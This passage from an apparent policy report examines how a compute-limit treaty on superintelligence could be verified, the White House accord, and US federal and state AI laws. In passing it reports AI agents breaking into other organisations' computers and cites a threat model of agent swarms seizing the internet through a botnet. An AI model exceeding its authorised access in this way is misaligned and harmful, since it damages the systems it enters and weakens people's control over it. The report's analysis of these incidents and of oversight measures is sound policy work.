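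| Hidden chips, in H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 16 kW | 2 years | Almost nothing |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | A cooling plant unusually large for the building |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the upper limit in under two weeks and look like a supermarket from above. But the drafters do not expect a model trained with that much computation to be dangerous with 2025 methods. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. It would take 1,000 chips 32 years to reach that limit, and 10,000 chips just over three. A treaty with the higher limit would be far easier to police, but it would also let developers build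 far more capable models. Nobody knows whether models become dangerous somewhere between the two limits, or at what point.

### Which checks are ready

| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Whether declared chips are present and switched on | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Satellite images | Data centres of about 10 MW and above | Usable now; poor for smaller sites |
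| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible with today's few suppliers |
| Video inspection | Whether chips are where the owner says | Relatively established |
| Asking an owner to return a randomly chosen chip | Whether the owner still has it | New |
| Recording a data centre's outside traffic | Evidence of what its chips were used for | Research |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips | What a chip is doing, without a visit | Two to five years of development |

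*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", with nuclear inspections as the model. Inspectors cannot watch everything continuously, and the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. The ratings for video inspection and chip returns come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on enforcing American export controls. It suggests using those controls to test methods that a treaty would need later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the paper on recording traffic, addresses a diplomatic problem as much as a technical one, because neither government would trust a monitoring device whose processor the other had made.

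Tracking new chips should be the easiest of the larger tasks because their production depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. China's growing domestic chip industry may eventually weaken this advantage.

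Chips that owners already have are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those would fill ten sites of 10,000 chips each. In the one open study they rely on, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a well-hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

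Intelligence agencies may be better than open research at finding secret projects, and the draft depends on them to do so. They have satellites, intercepted messages, financial records and informants. Article X adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A government that wanted to cheat would also have to recruit some of the few people who can advance frontier AI, and do it without anyone noticing that they had gone. But Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into sensitive military data centres, and the draft allows less physical access to such places. A large secret project would probably come to light eventually, but a rival government might not be willing to stake its security on that.

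*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their governments had signed a limit on underground tests in 1974 but ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing how to check it. The equivalent today would be for each country to let the other's inspectors try out their methods at one of its data centres before anyone signed a limit.

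### The naval treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention

In May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, advised the United States to talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports hotlines and voluntary norms but warns, citing two historical examples, that a formal limit constrains the party that complies, which gives an advantage to the one that cheats.

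The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. R Street writes that Japan left in 1934 and built freely, while the others found that they had organised their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised. This account is incomplete. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the treaty stayed in force until the end of 1936, and Japan laid down its giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, after the treaty had expired. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that let them exceed its limits if an outside country did, and they used that clause in 1938. The United States had also chosen for years to build fewer ships than the 1922 treaty allowed. While in force, the 1922 treaty held Japan to three tons of battleships for every five American tons.

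Still, notice helps only if the other countries can catch up in time. A battleship took years to build, but a country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could start training the same day. The draft tries to prevent this by making a departing state give up its chips, but a great power determined to leave would ignore that rule. Early withdrawal is therefore a bigger problem for an AI treaty than it was for the naval one.

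The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is better evidence for R Street's argument. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme enormously. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. R Street adds that South Africa and Iraq also cheated, although Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it.

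The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention did not disarm the United States. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. This history is a good argument for inspections and for protecting defectors, both of which the draft treaty includes.

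R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. The point about research is right, and it makes Article VIII the part of the draft most like the Biological Weapons Convention. The point about tonnage is weaker, because chips and training compute can be counted, if imperfectly. Tonnage counts were imperfect too, as Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than they declared. R Street's advice makes sense for promises that nobody can check, but it is much less convincing against a register of large data centres, which both sides could verify with existing methods.

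### Falling compute needs

Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold fall each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²² FLOP in about four years and two months at the slower rate, or in under 14 months at the faster rate. Sixteen unregistered chips could then train it in a week.

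Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would soon have to look for clusters too small to find, and eventually for home computers. The research ban is meant to keep that from becoming necessary. So the limits on chips, which inspectors can check fairly well, depend in the long run on a ban that is very hard to check. The ban would also have to hold every year, because a single discovery can greatly weaken the limits. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

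Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of two rival countries. As available compute grows during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast. The draft treaty would let the council slow the growth of compute by capping chip production, but growth would have to slow a great deal for a halt to last decades.

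AI systems that do research themselves would weaken the ban further, because it relies on watching people. Scher and colleagues let people keep using existing models because, when they wrote the draft, they judged that running those models would not obviously advance ASI much. By the time of AISI's letter to Burnham, companies were using AI to build their next models. If such models can do much of the research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train them. Barnett thinks containing a dangerous model this way might be "prohibitively difficult". The draft would at least need rewriting before anyone signed it.

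### The campaign for a prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence. He called for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026, and again that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. He rejects some company leaders' proposal to pace development, arguing that superintelligence would be no safer if it arrived later. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* addresses the question about China by calling for bilateral agreements first and for the United States and its allies to deter anyone else from building superintelligence.

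The idea has supporters in several parliaments. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and oblige the government to seek an international ban. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses have urged Burnham to support such a law and a treaty. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a similar bill. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Philip Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, had already called for Britain to lead on a moratorium. He admits that this is a hard time for global agreements, but argues that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems.

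Miotti promises that a ban would leave other AI alone, including AI for defence and business. The draft treaty would instead stop nearly all progress in general-purpose models, because its drafters think nobody can tell in advance which training run would go too far. Miotti's own detailed plan, written with others in 2025, is one of the two that start the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. A politician who supports the slogan "ban superintelligence" has therefore not yet chosen between limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

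### Lost benefits and doubts about the danger

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no technical or legal definition, and that a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all. He expects China to ignore a ban and would rather enforce existing laws against hacking, fraud and theft. A limit on compute avoids the definition problem, but lost progress is a fair objection to the draft treaty, and Scher and colleagues largely accept it. The drawbacks they list are that people would go without beneficial AI, America would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and inspections might leak secrets. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but reply that superintelligence could give far more power to perhaps one to ten people.

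Others doubt the danger itself. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls the story of machines taking over and killing everyone a science fiction trope. It argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for instance by producing vaccines quickly, and that a ban could deprive people of protection against pandemics or climate change. The draft would still permit narrow AI for developing drugs, which partly answers the objection. But if general models turned out to be much better at such work, people those models could have saved would die during a long halt.

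The drafters reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are guesses about something that has never happened, from people with no track record of similar predictions, but they show that the worry is common among those who know the technology. Someone who accepts the 10 per cent figure could reasonably support a halt, but only if they also believed that the treaty would work and would not itself lead to war. People who put the chance at one in a million would not accept restrictions anywhere near this severe.

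How long the halt lasts matters as much as how likely the danger is. The draft suggests ending it after years of successful research on making AI do what people intend, but leaves the details open. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers asking experts to compare the risk of catastrophe with and without the agreement over, for example, 25 years. Governments might be reluctant to join a treaty if outside experts could decide when it ended. But without a clear end, a temporary halt could become permanent because nobody was willing to take responsibility for lifting it.

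A government that doubts the danger could still take the less demanding early steps. Barnett argues for keeping a halt possible in case it becomes necessary, which mainly requires knowing where the chips are before they spread too widely to find. The draft's timetable starts with joint declarations, then moves to secure lines of contact, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only later to limits. The September agreement on an incident channel fits the second stage, but neither the American nor the Chinese text mentions telling the other side where the data centres are.

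## The White House accord and the disagreement inside the United States

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so an international agreement would have little effect without the United States. But Americans have not agreed on terms their government could propose to other countries. The closest they have come is a one-page accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, four days after the White House published its plan with China for an incident channel. The accord contains promises by companies, has no legal force and does not bind any government. The administration, Congress and the states disagree about whether stricter rules should follow.

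### The accord

The document's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Besides Trump, the signatories were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

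Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use, and that "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has any faults fixed.
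3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees the repairs.

The hacking clause comes close to the promise that AI does not spread. It also applies during training, so it would cover the agent at the Medicare portal, which the Californian and European rules do not clearly cover. However, none of the four layers requires a company to report failures to anyone outside it, so OpenAI's delay in warning Australia would not have broken the accord.

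The companies will also choose their own auditors. The government has appointed no common auditor, and there is no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

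Even the voluntary promises differ among American companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Google and Meta signed the accord but were not among the Call's first signatories.

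Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Joe Biden had obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, but three years later Congress had not made them law.

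A broken promise might still have some legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and that could include a company that advertised an independent audit but never held one. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But consumer protection law would be of little use to a foreign government whose server an American AI agent had entered.

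CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set some dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by 31 January as well.

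In its summary of the meeting, the White House described controls to stop models accessing systems in "unexpected" ways, but the accord uses the word "unintended". The accord's word is better because, after the summer of 2026, a company could hardly call a break-in by one of its agents unexpected.

### The American testing centre

The United States has a government body that could check some of this, but it has no role in the accord's four layers. That body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name the Associated Press uses. Its allocation of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, would pay for at most 20 days of the log review that OpenAI was running in early October.

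Trump's June order on testing frontier models before release left the process voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Its critics and supporters agreed that the government should look at the most capable models.

The lack of money also matters abroad. If the United States and China tried to agree on a common test for agents that break into computers, someone on the American side would have to design it, run it on American models and judge the Chinese results. With such a small budget, the centre would probably have to borrow people and equipment from the companies whose models it was testing, so Chinese officials might reasonably doubt the results.

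### Opposition to "globalist regulation"

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a more reasoned case to the Security Council. He supported international dialogue, but said that Americans' own representatives would "legislate and regulate" for them, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported. He advised other governments to do the same for their own people.

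Taken literally, this argument is about who should make the rules, and it would permit strict ones if Congress wrote them. But Trump also opposes strict rules at home. On 14 September he had argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that more restrictions could make the country less competitive.

Accounts of his speech in Shenzhen on 19 November reflect the same ambiguity. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* has "any form of robust regulation". In the first version he objects to foreign control, and in the second to strict rules, whoever sets them. Both reports include his warning that AI has "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully.

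Trump's support for a channel with China is consistent with either version, because the channel leaves each government in charge of its own companies. But the channel depends on companies reporting to Washington, and a national reporting requirement would be the kind of new rule that he says he does not need. In February his administration opposed a Utah bill that would have required incident reports.

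The administration has made its terms harder to define. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, and gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to prepare a legal definition for Congress. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53 per cent of respondents preferred the old term and 9 per cent the new one. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in the older sense, so they would read a treaty banning "super intelligence" differently from the White House, which now uses the term for AI in general.

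On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its members are considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, so the administration may hold them responsible for harm without new rules.

### Treasury, Commerce and chips

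Scott Bessent's Treasury Department leads the AI talks with China, but the Commerce Department decides which chips China may buy. Commerce's routine decisions about chip sales can therefore disrupt the talks even without an open dispute between the two departments.

Commerce has itself changed course more than once. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China. The November limits on renting restricted chips abroad followed, just before Trump met Xi.

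Congress may soon limit both departments. Members of both parties want to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and the party leaders in the House, Republican Mike Johnson and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries, have backed the idea. One bill that might be included, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

A permanent ban would rule out the concession Beijing most wants. Sheehan, who opposes trading chips for safeguards, might welcome that, but Bessent would have nothing to offer China on the subject.

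### Congress after the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members take office in January. The main positions on frontier AI range from no new limits to a ban.

| Position | Who supports it | Which models it covers | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
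| No new limits | Trump; Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican | None | Compliance with existing law |
| The FRONTIER Act | Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican | Those whose developers train above 10²⁶ operations | Risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representatives Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari | Those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A pause, then federal approval before release; a permanent ban on superintelligence |

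The day after the elections, Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, regulation of an "out of control industry" and a ban on superintelligence, all on "day 1" of the new Congress. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bill behind her demand. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

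The pause would start at 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the draft treaty's upper limit on training but a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP at which Miotti's plan starts its ban. The definition of superintelligence is harder to apply than this threshold. It includes any AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, and an inspector could dispute for years whether an AI does. It also includes any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which is as hard to test for as the draft treaty's definition.

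This bill would also have the United States pursue international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China".

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave it little chance of passing. The elections improved its chances somewhat, but many Democrats prefer narrower rules, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* notes that Ansari holds no leadership post.

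They also disagree about which committee should write those rules. As of October, Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. On 1 December, Chuck Schumer defeated a challenger who had backed a joint committee on AI to remain the Democratic leader in the Senate. A new cross-party House caucus of more than two dozen members plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction, but a caucus has no power to demand a company's records.

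The election results are weaker evidence of public opinion than they seem. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the question combined the two subjects, and the answers do not show what voters wanted done about either. Tom's Hardware notes that worries about electricity bills and noise from data centres drove much of the backlash. Someone who voted against a nearby data centre may have no view on loss of control of AI.

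### What the state laws require

While Congress debated, several states passed their own laws, which differ in whether they require companies to report failures or submit to audits. Utah's bill did not pass, but it is included with them because of how it failed.

| State measure | Main requirements | Type |
|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Reporting |
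| New York, RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Reporting |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety audits | Auditing |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state process for validating the people who audit AI | Rules for auditors |
| Utah, HB 286, not passed | Publish a safety plan; report safety incidents within 15 days | Reporting |

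These requirements make it easier for outsiders to learn how a model behaves, but they do not set a standard that its behaviour must meet. New York came closest to setting one in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that rule but kept the duties to publish and report.

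California's laws on auditors could strengthen the White House accord. Under the accord, a company can hire any auditor it considers independent, including one with little experience. If California's process became the normal qualification for auditors, companies would have a reason to hire auditors who had passed it, even though the accord doesn't mention them.

A US state cannot on its own turn its law into a binding international commitment. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any agreement or compact with a foreign power. California has signed non-binding memoranda on climate with Chinese ministries, and it could sign similar ones on AI testing. But if a California company's AI agent entered a Chinese server, the report would go to an office in California that has no part in the channel between Washington and Beijing.

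### The fight over federal pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, a principle called pre-emption. For more than a year, the technology industry and the White House have tried to use pre-emption to limit state rules on AI.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency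 Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state law.

Federal pressure can work even without the power to overturn state laws. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with one that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version had lost many of its safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called the bill "unfixable". The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. It died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then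 beat a sitting senator of his own party in a primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

The debate in Congress has turned to state laws. In June, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing such a freeze. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

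On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state with a 30-day deadline would have to adopt the federal one. Many comparisons would be less clear. For example, a state law might set a shorter deadline than the federal law but count only deaths and injuries as incidents, while the federal law also counted every unauthorised intrusion. A court would have to decide which law protects people better.

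Trahan's new version would also require companies to disclose how they use AI to build better AI and to undergo audits of that use. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The bill could then lose the Republican support it would need to become law under Trump.

Companies have a fair complaint about the differences between state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that differing definitions and duties cost small businesses most. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. It estimates that federal pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.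 About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is very weak evidence of what the few laws that cover frontier developers cost.

The two sides were closer at a panel in Washington on 1 December than one would expect from the lawsuits. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept control of issues such as deepfakes and children's safety. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A single national rule would be better for international purposes than fifty state rules, because a foreign government needs one definition of an incident and one office to contact. But if Congress froze the state laws without replacing them, the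 federal government would know less about American companies' failures than some states do now.

### Facts, priorities and trust

The participants in these disputes often want the same thing for different reasons, and better evidence would settle only part of what divides them.

People disagree about how likely loss of control is, which is a question of fact. At the UN, Trump compared warnings about AI to predictions that global warming would soon kill everyone. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the Sanders-Casar bill in a personal capacity, called a catastrophe for humanity the "most likely outcome" of the current course. The incidents of 2026 have not settled the question. Agents broke into other organisations' computers, but their developers could still switch them off. Scholz can see the break-ins as an early warning, while a sceptic can see them as a familiar kind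 of security failure.

Even people who agreed on the odds could disagree about whether to slow down. Guthrie doubts that China would hold back if America did. Casar replies that Chinese models are "trained on American models", so an American pause would slow China as well. He is probably right about the first few months, but Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. After that, America would fall behind if it kept pausing, which is why Casar's plan depends on a treaty with China. Guthrie's objection to a lasting pause is strong without such a treaty and much weaker with one.

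A pause would also delay benefits. In reply to Ansari's post, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer wrote that medical research using AI could save his life.

The White House has opposed AI rules from both the UN and the states. It says Congress should decide, but it has asked Congress to do as little as possible. Fiefia, a Republican like Trump, wants firm rules from the states. Schruers wants a national standard and could accept a good deal of regulation if it were uniform.

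Trust is the hardest of these to negotiate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, warns that large companies may use safety rules as a "moat" to keep out competitors. Casar also distrusts these companies, but he thinks government should control them more closely and that auditors paid by developers are not enough. He wants a federal agency like the one the United States created for nuclear weapons. Better evidence about AI would not change either man's mind, because their concerns are about who writes the rules and who pays the auditors.

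Some modest terms avoid most of these disputes. The accord and the FRONTIER Act both include internal controls and outside evaluation, and the bill and several states add incident reports. Even people who dismiss talk of extinction can support these reports, because they may still want to know when an American AI agent has broken into a foreign hospital's computers.

### What a treaty would need

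A president who wanted to promise such terms abroad would have to choose a legal form. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Even if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported a treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes. Senators can't start the process, because only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty. Trump's term lasts until January 2029.

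The requirement is difficult to meet but not impossible. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26. In 1999 it rejected a ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small violations. Opponents of an AI treaty would make the same argument about hidden data centres.

A president can make an executive agreement without a Senate vote, but the next president can drop it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Trump took the United States out, Biden brought it back, and Trump took it out again. A foreign government that rewrote its AI laws to fit an executive agreement with the United States would risk similar reversals.

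Domestic orders are no more durable. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. If the order had survived, the United States would already have the beginnings of the reporting system that the channel with China now lacks.

A middle course is for both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as they did in 1972 for the interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers. This would take a majority in each house and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats will have. The agreement would also need a president willing to negotiate it.

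Ratification offers only limited security against withdrawal, since presidents have left ratified treaties too. The Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

Any of these agreements would also need a domestic law to make American companies report incidents or admit inspectors. Congress could pass that law before any agreement was reached. If Trump signed it, the law would bind American developers whether or not China agreed to anything, and a later president could not cancel it by executive order. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of each house to override him. With every member voting, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, far more than the Democrats have.

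## What AI companies and researchers propose, and where they disagree

Between July and November 2026, leading figures at American AI companies asked governments to help slow down the AI industry. Their proposals go further than the White House accord, in which the companies promised to monitor and audit themselves. But each company, like each government, may be willing to hold back only if its rivals do too.

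### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that chief executives and chief scientists had signed alongside other staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By the time Willison wrote about the letter, it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

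The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The aim is to have "the option to buy time" for security measures and stronger oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a later slowdown and did not ask for one now.

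The letter commits nobody to anything and does not specify the tools. These would presumably include an agreed measure of progress, a way to check what rivals are training, and legal permission for competitors to discuss it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the letter reflects a belief that no company can risk slowing down alone.

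### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had earlier asked for tools, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) he proposed a plan. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do far more damage, and feared that within 6 to 12 months it could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

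When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers. Today's models do show these problems, and researchers can study them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on safety.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks already have supervisors who work this way. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of "unchecked" progress. Finally,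 democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

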